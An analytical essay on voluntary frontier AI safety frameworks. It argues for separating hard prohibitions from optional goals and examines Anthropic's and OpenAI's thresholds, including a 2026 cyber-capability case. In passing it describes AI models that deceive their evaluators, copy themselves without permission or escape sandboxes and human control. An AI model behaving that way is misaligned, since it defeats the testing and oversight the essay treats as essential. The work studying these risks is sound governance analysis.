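# Hard commitments and optional goals in voluntary frontier AI safety frameworks

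## What voluntary safety frameworks promise, and the case for two tiers

In a frontier AI safety framework, a company that builds some of the most capable AI models explains how it will look for severe risks from those models and what it will do about them. The usual concerns are help with biological or chemical weapons, automated cyberattacks, and models that escape their developers' control. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI calls its the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind calls its the Frontier Safety Framework. No law required the first of these companies to write one. The European Union and California now attach legal duties to such documents, but each company still writes its own text.

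A company in that position has to decide how firmly to bind itself. One proposal is a two-tier framework. The company writes a short list of hard commitments, which it keeps without weighing them against its other aims, and a separate list of optional goals, which it pursues in public and may miss.

### Thresholds, safeguards and if-then commitments

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability in a model that triggers a duty or a recommendation. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, quotes one from Anthropic's policy at the time: the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to create or obtain and then deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A safeguard is a measure that lowers risk, such as strong security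 around a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model.

Under an if-then commitment, a company whose model has capability X must have safeguards Y in place, and it will delay deployment or development if it needs time to prepare them. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea in 2023, explained it in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In his example, the capability is advising a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The company may then offer the model only in ways that would reliably stop a determined user from getting such advice, and it may store the model only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to get at the weights. It needs both safeguards because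 someone who has the weights can undo the training that makes a model refuse. A company that cannot meet these conditions should not deploy the model or even keep it.

The promise appeals partly because people can agree to it while disagreeing about when, or whether, a dangerous capability will arrive. Those who expect the capability soon get safeguards soon, and those who think it will never arrive expect to do little beyond running the tests. Karnofsky also hoped that voluntary adoption would serve as a prototype for regulation.

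Actual frameworks follow the pattern loosely. Of the twelve that METR compared in December 2025, all had deployment safeguards and some procedure for updating the policy. Nine had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development. The "or stop" that gives an if-then commitment its force was therefore missing for deployment in a quarter of the frameworks and for development in a third.

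### From one company to twelve

Anthropic published the first voluntary safety framework in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year, and most later frameworks came after governments got involved. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which is reproduced in the AGORA archive of AI policy documents. Each of the sixteen promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in early 2025. Four more companies joined later.

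METR's December 2025 list included twelve companies, and *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) still counted twelve in September 2026. Only ten of the sixteen original signatories are on METR's list, which also includes two companies that were not original signatories, Magic and NVIDIA. The six missing signatories are IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. Some of them may have published something that METR did not count, but by METR's count, more than a third of the original signatories had not fulfilled the only commitment in the agreement that had a deadline.

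### What the Seoul text asks for

Paragraphs II to IV are the core of the agreement. Each company sets thresholds at which severe risks from a model, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", monitors how close its models are to breaching them, and explains how it will keep risks within them. If a model meets or exceeds a threshold, the company develops or deploys it further only if the company judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. In the document's strongest sentence, the companies commit, "in the extreme", "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation can keep the risk below the threshold.

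That is an unusual prohibition for an industry to accept, but the company defines nearly every term in it. The company chooses the thresholds, which it may base on capabilities, estimated risk, existing safeguards, deployment setting or other factors. It decides which "trusted actors" to consult about them, including its home government "as appropriate". It judges whether its own mitigations work. Under Paragraph VIII, it agrees to explain how outsiders take part in assessing the risks, "if at all". It may withhold information that is too commercially sensitive to justify publishing, and it may change its approach later if it publicly explains why.

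The company should explain how it arrived at its thresholds and give specific examples of situations that would pose intolerable risk, and it should be possible to tell whether a model has breached a threshold. These constraints use the word "should", whereas the main undertakings use "will".

A company could therefore technically comply with the Seoul prohibition by setting thresholds that no model will ever reach. Even a company acting in good faith can end up with an odd threshold, since reasonable drafters already set them differently. In the excerpts that METR collected, OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical threats depends on whether a model gives a novice meaningful help beyond the tools available in 2021. Meta's depends on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. If a rival's model already offers the same help, Meta's wording seems to let a new model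 pass, while OpenAI would still compare it with the tools of 2021.

The consequences of crossing a threshold also varied. When Karnofsky compared the three early frameworks in 2024, OpenAI had tied its risk scores to bans on deployment and on further development. Google DeepMind chose mitigations case by case, and if a model reached a threshold too early, the company would either pause work "or implement additional protocols". Both approaches are compatible with the Seoul text.

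In the same document, under the heading of current best practice, the signatories also agreed to test their models for severe threats, "work toward information sharing", invest in cybersecurity, prioritise research on societal risks, and build AI to help address the world's greatest challenges. The word "commitment" therefore covers both refusing to build a dangerous model and hoping to benefit the world.

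### The two-tier proposal and its rivals

A two-tier framework would separate hard commitments from optional goals. The first tier would contain hard commitments, which are promises to do or not do a stated thing, with no discretion to weigh it against other aims once its conditions are met. The natural candidates are promises not to do things that almost anyone would call intolerable, such as releasing, without safeguards, a model that can guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. The second tier would contain optional goals, which the company says it will pursue but may miss without breaking its framework. Security good enough to keep out a hostile state's intelligence service might be one. In its February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic described one set of targets as "not hard commitments but rather public goals". The hope is that a company will accept strict rules if there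 are few of them, and will announce ambitious goals if missing them is not a breach.

Some critics would make every commitment binding. They argue that outsiders can rely on a promise only if the company cannot reweigh it later, and that an optional tier would let a company downgrade promises it no longer wants to keep. More optional language would also do little to make existing commitments clearer. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed twelve frameworks and found the commitments so vague that readers would struggle to predict what a company would do or to determine afterwards whether it had kept its word.

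The opposite view is that everything should stay flexible, because companies are writing thresholds for models that do not yet exist, using immature tests, and an early rule may force expensive action against the wrong risk. A company that stops while its rivals carry on may also give up its position without making anyone safer. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz's critical commentary on the rewritten policy, reports that Karnofsky himself now considers the strategy of specific commitments an error and prefers aspirational goals.

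A third group would not rely on voluntary rules at all, because a company that writes its own rules can also change them on its own. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that when Anthropic revised its policy in May 2025, no outside body could object, demand a justification or impose consequences. Zhu followed 710 commitments through twelve pairs of successive framework versions and found that 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. That figure should be treated with some caution, because the coding rules count a commitment as weakened even if the same revision also strengthened it, and because language models did much of the coding, with no human coder independent of the author. Still, there would have to be a great deal of miscoding for the true share to be below half.

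This last position is an objection to who writes the rules, and it leaves open what the rules should look like. A legislature would also have to decide which conduct to forbid and which to encourage, so someone who trusts only statutes still needs a way to sort the two. The other two rival positions compete directly with the two-tier proposal. Much of that dispute depends on whether an organisation can keep applying one list strictly while it also maintains a looser one.

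In a 1969 study of the GATT trade agreement, John Jackson saw a danger in mixing "norms of obligation" with "norms of aspiration" in one instrument, because states might come to treat their strict duties as aspirations too. Wibren van der Burg cites the point with approval in *The Morality of Aspiration*. The Seoul text mixes the two in this way. Separate, clearly labelled lists are the obvious remedy, but Jackson's worry would apply to some degree to any single document that holds both.

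### Fuller on duty and aspiration

Van der Burg was writing about an older version of the same distinction, which the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller drew in *The Morality of Law* (1964). Fuller's morality of duty starts with the basic rules that an ordered society cannot do without, most of which begin "thou shalt not". His morality of aspiration starts with excellence and the fullest use of human powers. People do wrong when they break a duty, but not when they merely fall short of excellence. Borrowing from Adam Smith, Fuller compared duty to the rules of grammar and aspiration to critics' advice on writing beautifully.

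His example was gambling for high stakes. A moralist of duty asks whether it does enough harm to justify a general ban, and could then draft a statute using much the same method. A moralist of aspiration asks whether gambling is worthy of a human being and may come to disdain it, but that disdain has no direct bearing on what the law should forbid.

Fuller thought that law can enforce duties but cannot compel excellence, because excellence is harder to judge than failure. At the lower end of the scale, people can recognise a defective performance with comparative certainty and write formal standards for it. This makes penalties workable, and societies impose them through due process. Toward the top, people become less able to judge what someone else has done, so committees award prizes and honorary degrees informally, often in private, and few people object.

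Fuller argued that people can recognise what is bad without first knowing what would be perfect. In his example, a workman's companion who is asked for a hammer knows not to hand over a screwdriver or a length of rope, even if he has no idea what the job is. This seems to be Fuller's most useful point for anyone drafting a safety framework, because a company can rule out selling advice on weapons of mass destruction before it settles what safe AI would look like.

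Fuller pictured a scale with an invisible pointer marking where duty ends and aspiration begins. If the pointer sits too high, obligation stifles experiment and spontaneity. If it sits too low, people start to qualify their obligations by their own standards, like Fuller's imagined poet who throws his wife into the river because he thinks he will write better without her. A company would be reasoning the same way if it waived a prohibition because it expected its next model to do so much good. Van der Burg makes a similar point about medicine. A doctor intent on curing cancer may sacrifice her current patients if she has no firm minimum duties, and a doctor who only follows protocol may fail to give patients what they need.

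Fuller's duties are enforceable because gross failures are easy to recognise. The analogy with AI companies is weakest on this point, because it is hard to tell when a model has crossed a threshold. In the decisive experiment Karnofsky describes, novices would try to make and release a weapon with the model's help. Nobody can run that experiment, so testers use easier substitutes. These can understate the danger if testers prompt the model badly, or overstate it if the model memorised similar problems in training.

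Van der Burg observes that norms higher on Fuller's scale are less binding, vaguer, and more subjective to interpret. These properties do not vary together in norms for AI companies. "Do not deploy a model that poses intolerable risk" is about as grave as a norm can be, yet it is very vague. "Publish a risk report twice a year" is precise and very easy to check, but it is not a precondition of social life. Gravity alone is therefore not enough to sort conduct into tiers.

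Fuller's gambler answers to a separate legislator, whereas a company with a voluntary framework writes the rules, is bound by them, and very often judges its own compliance. Fuller holds that the meaning of a duty lies in its resistance to qualification, and a rule that a company wrote for itself is only as resistant as its amendment procedure makes it.

The optional goals in these frameworks also differ from the excellence Fuller had in mind, something like artistic greatness, which no inspector could measure. Many of them are engineering projects, such as better security and more thorough tests, that a regulator could in principle require and check. Companies leave them optional because they are expensive, nobody yet knows how to do them, or competitors are not doing them. When those reasons no longer apply, a goal can become a duty. Something similar happened in Dutch medical law, where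 a bill called for doctors to provide "the care of a good caregiver" and a late amendment tied that phrase to the existing professional standard. Van der Burg complains that this reduced an aspiration to a duty, but in AI safety the same change might be welcome.

Finally, Fuller grounded duty in reciprocity, and he accepted that a person is released once it is perfectly clear that others have no intention of reciprocating. A company with reckless rivals could cite this in its defence. But Fuller also described two men who promise each other to donate equal sums to the same charity. If one backs out, fairness excuses the other, provided the charity has not acquired rights of its own in the meantime. The public is in roughly the charity's position, so it is much less clear that rivals can release a company from a promise made to the public than from what it owes them.

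## Deciding what to prohibit and what to leave as a goal

A company that adopts two tiers still has to decide which promises should be hard commitments and which should be optional goals. The gravity of the conduct can't settle this alone, but a drafter can sort most promises by asking five questions. A promise normally belongs with the optional goals if the harm it addresses isn't severe enough. If it fails on any other question, the drafter should try rewording it first, because a new version can often address the same concern and pass.

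### Five questions about a candidate rule

A hard commitment makes sense only where a breach would cause harm that is irreversible and so severe that hardly any benefit could excuse it. Elsewhere, discretion is valuable because it lets a company weigh benefits it did not foresee and correct mistakes. Publishing the weights of a dangerous model is a clear case for prohibition. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, note that a company can quickly withdraw a model it serves through its own interface, but cannot make a model unavailable once its weights are public.

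The company should also be able to comply alone, because it cannot answer for anyone else's conduct. It can always decline to release a model, but it cannot keep the world's total risk low while others release theirs. Anthropic relies on this difference in its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Its earlier policy committed it to bringing the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. The company now argues that society cares about the combined risk, and that if one developer paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. This argument conflates whether a promise is effective with whether one company can keep it. If Anthropic is right, keeping the old promise alone might achieve little, but a company could still do it, whereas no company could keep a promise about the combined risk alone.

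Someone outside the responsible team must be able to detect a breach, or the rule will bind only people who would have behaved well anyway. Raman and colleagues suggest that several evaluators with access to the same resources should reach the same verdict on whether a model has crossed the threshold. However, one researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), who was worried about AI systems rapidly improving AI, complained that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from that danger. A drafter who wants a checkable rule will usually have to accept one that tracks the danger imperfectly.

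Whether to prohibit something depends partly on whether the company can comply by the time the rule applies. If it can't, it will have to break the rule or rewrite it, unless it persuades itself that the trigger hasn't been reached. That last outcome is probably the worst, because it corrupts the tests that all the other rules depend on.

Finally, a rule should still be right when people know more. Anthropic's list of revisions shows how quickly technical details become outdated. Its framework originally had a threshold that automatically triggered stricter safeguards for models that can copy themselves and survive on their own. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced it with a checkpoint that prompts further testing, having concluded that these abilities, at the level it first had in mind, did not require the stricter safeguards. The same revision dropped a required sixfold safety buffer in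 testing. It also doubled the interval between full evaluations from three months to six, because the shorter interval had pushed teams to run frequent tests at the expense of good ones. The threshold about helping people with basic technical training make weapons has lasted better, although the table in the July 2026 version no longer includes radiological or nuclear weapons, only chemical and biological ones.

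A former researcher at a frontier company, interviewed for the same study, called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". That seems a fair description of hard commitments. They work well for prohibiting conduct that people will still condemn in five years, but very badly for setting test methods.

### Acts, outcomes and levels of risk

The choice between a prohibition and a goal depends heavily on whether the rule would cover an act, an outcome or a level of risk. A company worried about biological weapons could prohibit an act by promising not to release a model that can guide a novice through making one unless tested filters are in place. It could prohibit an outcome by promising that nobody will ever use its models to make such a weapon. Or it could prohibit a level of risk by promising that its models will never raise the yearly chance of a biological catastrophe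 by more than one in a million.

The outcome is severe, and no discovery is likely to make it acceptable. But whether it happens depends on outsiders, so a company that promises to prevent it is promising something partly beyond its control. Anthropic expects to keep meeting its standard for this threat but declines to guarantee it, because attackers keep adapting. A breach also comes to light too late. A developer can test a capability before release, but rules about uses and outcomes can be enforced only after misconduct or harm, according to the survey *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026).

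A limit on risk comes closest to what people care about. It can stay fixed while the estimates improve, and a company can comply alone if the limit covers only its own models. But it is hard to tell whether a model exceeds the limit. Raman and colleagues warn that estimates for rare and novel catastrophes rest on debatable assumptions and tend to yield a very broad plausible range where a clear line is needed. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which reports on a technical workshop, definitions of intolerable risk are still largely qualitative or based on capabilities, and probabilistic methods are only emerging. If honest estimates for a model ran from one in ten thousand to one in ten million, a company with a limit of one in a million could find a respectable expert to say the model was safely below it. The thresholds that companies choose for themselves under the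 Seoul agreement have the same weakness.

Prohibiting acts is much more practical than prohibiting outcomes, because a company controls its own acts, other people can often see them, and the company can nearly always refrain from them. But the act is only a stand-in for the harm. Releasing a model, for example, injures nobody until someone misuses it. A forbidden act may turn out to be harmless, or the harm may arise in a way that the rule does not cover. A sensible drafter will therefore prohibit acts in the hard tier, name the outcome that each prohibition is meant to prevent, and use risk estimates to decide when to revise the prohibition.

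Most frameworks tie a prohibited act to a capability trigger, and the trigger is harder to verify than the act. Anyone can see that a company has released a model, but experts can disagree about whether the model could have guided a novice.

Prohibitions on a model's behaviour need separate care. In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), the computer scientist Stuart Russell and eight colleagues divide red lines into unacceptable uses by people and unacceptable behaviours by AI systems, such as a system copying itself without permission. They expect governments to police uses mainly by penalising them afterwards, and behaviours partly by setting design requirements beforehand. For a developer, though, a model's behaviour is an outcome, because the developer trains the model but does not choose each thing it does. It can't honestly promise that none of its models will ever copy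 itself without permission, but it can promise not to deploy a model that has done so in testing.

### What others would forbid

Raman and colleagues, at UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, made one of the fullest attempts to define intolerable risk. Their very broad definition covers severe harm to public safety and human rights, economic loss, inequality, and even unwelcome changes in a society's values. They chose eight categories of risk that most company and government policies already treated as priorities: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, model autonomy, persuasion, deception, toxic content, discrimination and socioeconomic disruption. Their first draft, in November 2024, covered only malicious uses of dangerous capabilities. They widened it after a workshop because they thought the most likely harms would build up gradually as high-impact systems spread through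 critical fields.

They propose a threshold for each category. A model crosses the weapons threshold if it is "substantially more useful" for planning and carrying out an attack than sources such as the internet and technical manuals. It crosses the deception threshold if it can substantially and persistently mislead its evaluators about what it can do or how safe it is. It crosses the socioeconomic disruption threshold if it can displace so many jobs that, without measures such as a basic income, large groups would have no means to live.

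The method behind these thresholds is to describe how a harm could come about, compare what people could do with and without the model, estimate likelihood and severity, and then draw the line early, when the risk has increased substantially but is not yet severe. For models whose weights will be public, that might be halfway to the ability of a human expert. The line would also be earlier for biological weapons than for cyberattacks, because physical defences are slower and more expensive to build than software patches.

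A company could not copy these thresholds unchanged into its hard tier. Raman and colleagues write that "intolerable risks are absolute", with no benefit that could justify leaving them unaddressed, but they also say that some thresholds should prompt more risk management rather than a halt, and that they are not drawing red lines for intolerable outcomes. The weapons threshold does well on the five questions, but the one for lost jobs fails almost at once as a promise by a single company. A company can't provide a basic income or tell how many of the losses it caused, so this work belongs to a government.

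The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the United Nations in September 2025 with more than 300 prominent signatories, asks governments to agree on international prohibitions by the end of 2026. It defines a red line as a prohibition on something too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. Its examples of forbidden uses are:

- letting AI make nuclear launch decisions
- lethal weapons without meaningful human control
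- social scoring and mass surveillance
- AI systems that pose as humans
- child sexual abuse material and hidden manipulation of children
- mass manipulation by systems more persuasive than human experts

Under behaviours, it would forbid the uncontrolled release of agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure and the deployment of systems that help develop weapons of mass destruction. It would also forbid systems that can replicate or greatly improve themselves without authorisation, and systems that people could not shut down immediately if they lost control of them.

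The call's organisers picked examples that they thought rival states could accept, and they describe red lines as the "lowest common denominator". They cite agreement between the United States and China on human control of nuclear weapons, and the UNESCO recommendation against social scoring, which 193 member states adopted. They do not endorse any particular red line and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats. Choosing examples by agreement gives a different list from choosing them by severity. The examples would forbid chatbots from posing as humans, although a single deception of that kind is rarely catastrophic. The call also warns about mass unemployment, but none of its examples would forbid causing it.

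Several of these lines are addressed more to states and armies than to developers, but a developer can adopt its own version by refusing to supply the technology. The campaign cites Anthropic, which in early 2026 refused to give up terms in its $200 million contract with the US Department of War that ruled out fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Rivals remained free to take the work, so this is a fairly good example of a company keeping a prohibition alone at considerable financial risk.

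The organisers also report that the same six areas of risk came up in every one of their workshops, which they see as a possible convergence on what is unacceptable. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the campaign convened the workshops itself and such events tend to attract people who already share the worry. It is also much easier to agree on an area of risk than on exactly where to draw a line within it. One workshop brought 76 experts from 16 countries to London in December 2025, and The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) records that the specific lines discussed there, including an outright ban on models that update their own weights in real time, did not have full consensus. Participants also pointed out that AI systems already help to improve AI systems, and that any limit placed along this continuous process would look arbitrary.

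Russell and his colleagues want a red line to be clear, obviously justified and the same everywhere, and they test nine candidates against these criteria. They concede that "no advising on weapons of mass destruction" is hard to define, because what counts as effective advice depends on the intent and background knowledge of the person asking. This prohibition has perhaps the widest support, but it isn't clear enough to meet their standard, at least until someone adds more detail.

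### Anthropic's two targets

The best evidence on what is achievable comes from Anthropic, which used to set its future requirements as AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 is a set of safeguards for models that could help people with basic technical training make weapons. It requires strong resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions) and better protection of the weights. Anthropic never set out ASL-4 in much detail, but staff generally took it to mean protecting the weights against state-backed attackers.

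Holden Karnofsky, who advises on the policy at Anthropic, thinks the two targets had opposite effects. He believes the company would not have reached its present resistance to jailbreaks on weapons topics without something very much like the policy. Researchers prioritised the filters that screen for such requests largely because of pressure from ASL-3. Much of the remaining work was organisational, and a public target gave busy people in different departments a common reason to do it. Engineers had to build the filters into production systems and keep their running costs low. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests the filters had blocked, decided who could have an exemption, and got partner platforms to run the same protections.

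The ASL-4 requirement produced nothing comparable. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would cross the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to secure the weights against states by then without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting it so tightly that the effect would be similar. Staff could try approaches that were unlikely to work, or improve security bit by bit and hope the requirement would not apply soon. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would have forced the company to slow down, so there was enormous pressure to find that it hadn't. Karnofsky says he felt this pressure, though he does not think anyone made an unreasonable call.

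He helped design both policies, promoting the original approach in 2023 and leading the 2026 rewrite, so he is admitting his own mistake while defending the remedy he chose. His account of the pressure on testing is fairly credible, since it embarrasses both him and his employer. His explanation is less certain. ASL-4 was harder than ASL-3, but it was also more distant and much vaguer, and any of these differences could have weakened the effort. There is also no second company to compare.

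In May 2025, the month it activated its ASL-3 protections, Anthropic also removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. The company reasoned that the weapons scenario involves large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to result from a jailbreak than from theft, and that few employees could steal the weights anyway. This may well be correct, but narrowing the target was part of what made it achievable.

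Karnofsky has doubts even about the success. He is unsure whether the work on jailbreaks deserved all the effort it received, and he worries that on security, a few prominent measures drew attention away from many dull but useful ones. A strict target that is slightly wrong pushes people in a slightly wrong direction. ASL-3 was a hard commitment at the time, with a delay as the penalty for missing it, so the experience does show that a hard commitment can drive demanding work when the work is feasible. It is much weaker evidence about whether an optional goal would have done the same.

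### Eight candidates

The entries below apply the five questions to eight candidate commitments. They are judgements, and several could reasonably be argued the other way.

| Candidate commitment | Severe and irreversible? | Can comply alone? | Breach visible? | Achievable in time? | Likely to stay right? | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release no model that can guide novices to biological weapons unless tested filters are in place | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Mostly | Hard |
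| Never publish the weights of such a model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Hard |
| Publish a risk report every six months | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Hard, in support of other rules |
| Deploy no model that testers have caught persistently deceiving them | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Mostly | Hard; better detection is a goal |
| Stop development if AI doubles the pace of AI progress | Possibly | Yes | Poorly | Only by stopping | No | Goal, with a hard duty to disclose |
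| Secure model weights against the best-resourced states | Yes | Doubtful | Poorly | No | Mostly | Goal, with a hard limit on what the company builds |
| Ensure that nobody uses the company's models in a mass-casualty attack | Yes | No | Afterwards | No guarantee | Yes | Goal |
| Keep the yearly chance of catastrophe from the company's models below a fixed figure | Yes | Yes | No | Unknown | Yes | Goal |

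The risk report is an exception to the rule about severity. A late report hurts nobody directly, but without reports outsiders would struggle to check whether a developer is keeping its other commitments, including the serious prohibitions. The duty is also precise and takes little work to meet. Procedural duties of this kind can therefore go in the hard tier.

Deception is hard to prohibit because if a model fools its evaluators completely, they will record that it is honest. The rule therefore has to refer to deception that testers have found, which leaves out the most dangerous case. To cover that case, a company can only commit to searching harder, and nobody yet knows how much searching would be enough.

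The danger from the pace of AI progress may be very large, but a rule for it still isn't ready. Anthropic's threshold is met if a model could replace the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if progress in AI capabilities doubles for reasons that probably include automation. The company revised the threshold in April 2026 and again in July, when it decided that a steady overall pace would not count even if progress would have slowed sharply without AI help. It also admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". A company could not responsibly tie an automatic halt to a measure that changed twice in four months, but it could firmly promise to publish its estimate and let outsiders examine it.

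### When the most important duty is out of reach

Weight security exposes a weakness in this method. The hard commitment to filters protects people only until someone steals the weights, and keeping a capable state from stealing them takes security that the table lists as a goal. A company could therefore keep all its hard commitments while missing the goal they depend on. A measure needed to prevent an intolerable harm may be the most demanding one on the list, and asking whether it is achievable will tend to exclude it from the hard commitments.

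Basing duties on what is achievable also rewards neglect, because a company that spends little on security makes strong security less achievable and would therefore face a lighter duty.

Russell and his colleagues would object for a different reason. They think a useful red line should be hard to comply with, requiring much more than simple output filters, so that developers have to improve their safety engineering. If they are right, a drafter who screens out difficult duties will lose the useful ones. The ASL-4 experience counts against the extreme version of this view, because a demand that staff thought impossible did not force much engineering. But they were thinking of regulation, which could put the same burden on every developer, so the right level of difficulty is probably lower for a voluntary commitment.

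The best reply to the main objection is that a company can promise not to proceed without a safeguard even if it cannot promise to have the safeguard. For example, it may be unable to secure weights against the best-resourced states within two years, but it can still refrain from building a model whose theft would be catastrophic until the weights are that secure. Raman and colleagues cite a survey in which almost 97% of experts thought it technically feasible to halt development or deployment immediately when a model breaches a threshold. So the security programme can be an optional goal while the refusal to build without that security is a hard commitment, in the familiar if-then form. This also removes the reward for neglect, because a company that underinvests in security will have to stop sooner.

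This seems to me to answer the objection logically, since a company has no excuse for leaving a prohibition out of the first tier just because the safeguard it requires is out of reach. The company may still be unwilling to adopt the prohibition. Anthropic has dropped its unconditional promise to pause, on the grounds that pausing alone could leave the world less safe. That argument is about rivals, not about whether stopping is possible. Anthropic also now lists security at roughly the fourth of RAND's five levels as a recommendation for the whole industry, while its own promise is to complete ambitious "moonshot" research projects on security.

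A company in that position still has options other than stopping entirely. It can firmly commit to keeping its most dangerous models off outside servers, or to offering them only to a few vetted customers until security improves. These rules cost money, but they pass all five questions and reduce what a thief could reach or a customer could misuse. The company can also say plainly that it lacks a safeguard it considers necessary. Anthropic partly does this by publishing its own plans beside its recommendations for the industry, and by promising to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms. This disclosure shows readers the gap but does not prevent theft.

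It also matters a lot who decides that a requirement is unachievable. In the survey that Raman and colleagues cite, between 51% and 78% of experts wanted third parties to set the thresholds, and the case for outside judgement is at least as strong here. Only the company knows its engineering well enough to say what it could achieve in two years, but it also saves money if it says it could achieve little. It should at least have to publish its reasons for moving a necessary safeguard into the optional tier and its estimate of what meeting the requirement would cost, so that outside engineers can tell whether the company is unable to meet the requirement or unwilling to pay for it.

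## Writing a prohibition that outsiders can check

A company has to word a hard commitment so that outsiders can tell whether it has kept it. A complete prohibition specifies seven things: whom it binds, what triggers it, what it forbids, how much evidence is enough, who decides, what the exceptions are, and what follows a breach. If the drafter leaves one out, whoever applies the rule will have to settle it later, and in a voluntary framework that is usually the company. "We will not release dangerous models" specifies only the forbidden act and, very roughly, the trigger. The company could release a model through a partner, or its chief executive could decide that the model wasn't dangerous, and nobody could show that the company had broken the promise.

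OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a useful text to analyze because in September 2026 OpenAI placed one of its models at the framework's highest level for the first time. The text may soon change. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced on 18 August 2026 that the company would "evolve" the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described a rewrite in progress. On 28 September, the company was still working on a framework to codify its newer practices, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. No replacement seems to have appeared, so version 2, dated 15 April 2025, is the newest text available.

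OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document for Californian and European law, names the American and Irish companies responsible for compliance. The Preparedness Framework is less precise about whom it binds, since it just uses "we".

### The High and Critical levels

OpenAI tracks three areas in which a model could contribute to severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Each area has two capability thresholds.

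| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making a biological threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal |
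| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, as shown by a superhuman research agent or by several months of progress at five times the 2024 speed |

If a model reaches High, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before deploying it, and suitable security controls while developing it. These requirements vary by area. For a High cyber model, OpenAI also requires safeguards against the model's own misaligned behaviour before large-scale internal use. The table of duties lists only security controls for self-improvement.

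If a model reaches Critical, safeguards must be in place during development too, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI had not worked out what safeguards would be enough at that level when it wrote the text, so for all three areas it added an instruction to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and controls that meet a Critical standard.

The training halt is the hardest rule in the framework for outsiders to check, even though it looks like the strictest. Outsiders can see when OpenAI releases a model, but not whether it is still training one. The halt also ends once OpenAI has "specified" the safeguards, and the framework leaves open where it must do so, in how much detail, and whether anyone has to agree that they are good enough.

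The first real case came in August 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI paused the Astra work that fell short of its new security requirements and let the rest continue. On 1 September, it designated the model Critical and announced in the same post, *Path to Astra* (2026), that its safeguards were sufficient for release. It released the model two days later.

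It is hard to say whether this complied with the halt. One reader could argue that OpenAI should have treated the threshold as reached on 7 August, when the framework contained no Critical standard, and should have stopped all development of Astra until it had one. Another could argue that Astra reached the threshold only when OpenAI designated it, and that by then the company had specified new safeguards and put them in place. The text supports both readings, but under the second, a company could always avoid the halt by delaying the designation until its safeguards were ready.

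The 25-day gap between those two dates depends entirely on the standard of evidence. The framework does not specify whether a model crosses a threshold when OpenAI has shown that it has the capability or when OpenAI cannot rule that out. It leaves the determination to "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". In the companion document, OpenAI reports that it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out, "out of an abundance of caution". That is sensible, but OpenAI describes it as past practice and not as a commitment, so it could stop without breaking a promise.

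The threshold also needs interpreting. OpenAI describes expert-led tests in which Astra escaped a hardened browser's sandbox, and in which it went from an ordinary user's privileges to full control of a hardened operating system. A sceptic could ask whether this amounts to "many" critical systems. OpenAI chose the cautious reading, but a less careful company could have used the same word to justify a delay.

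### Will, should, strive to and may

OpenAI had also written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. As far as outsiders can tell, it did not do so, but it broke no commitment because it had only stated an expectation.

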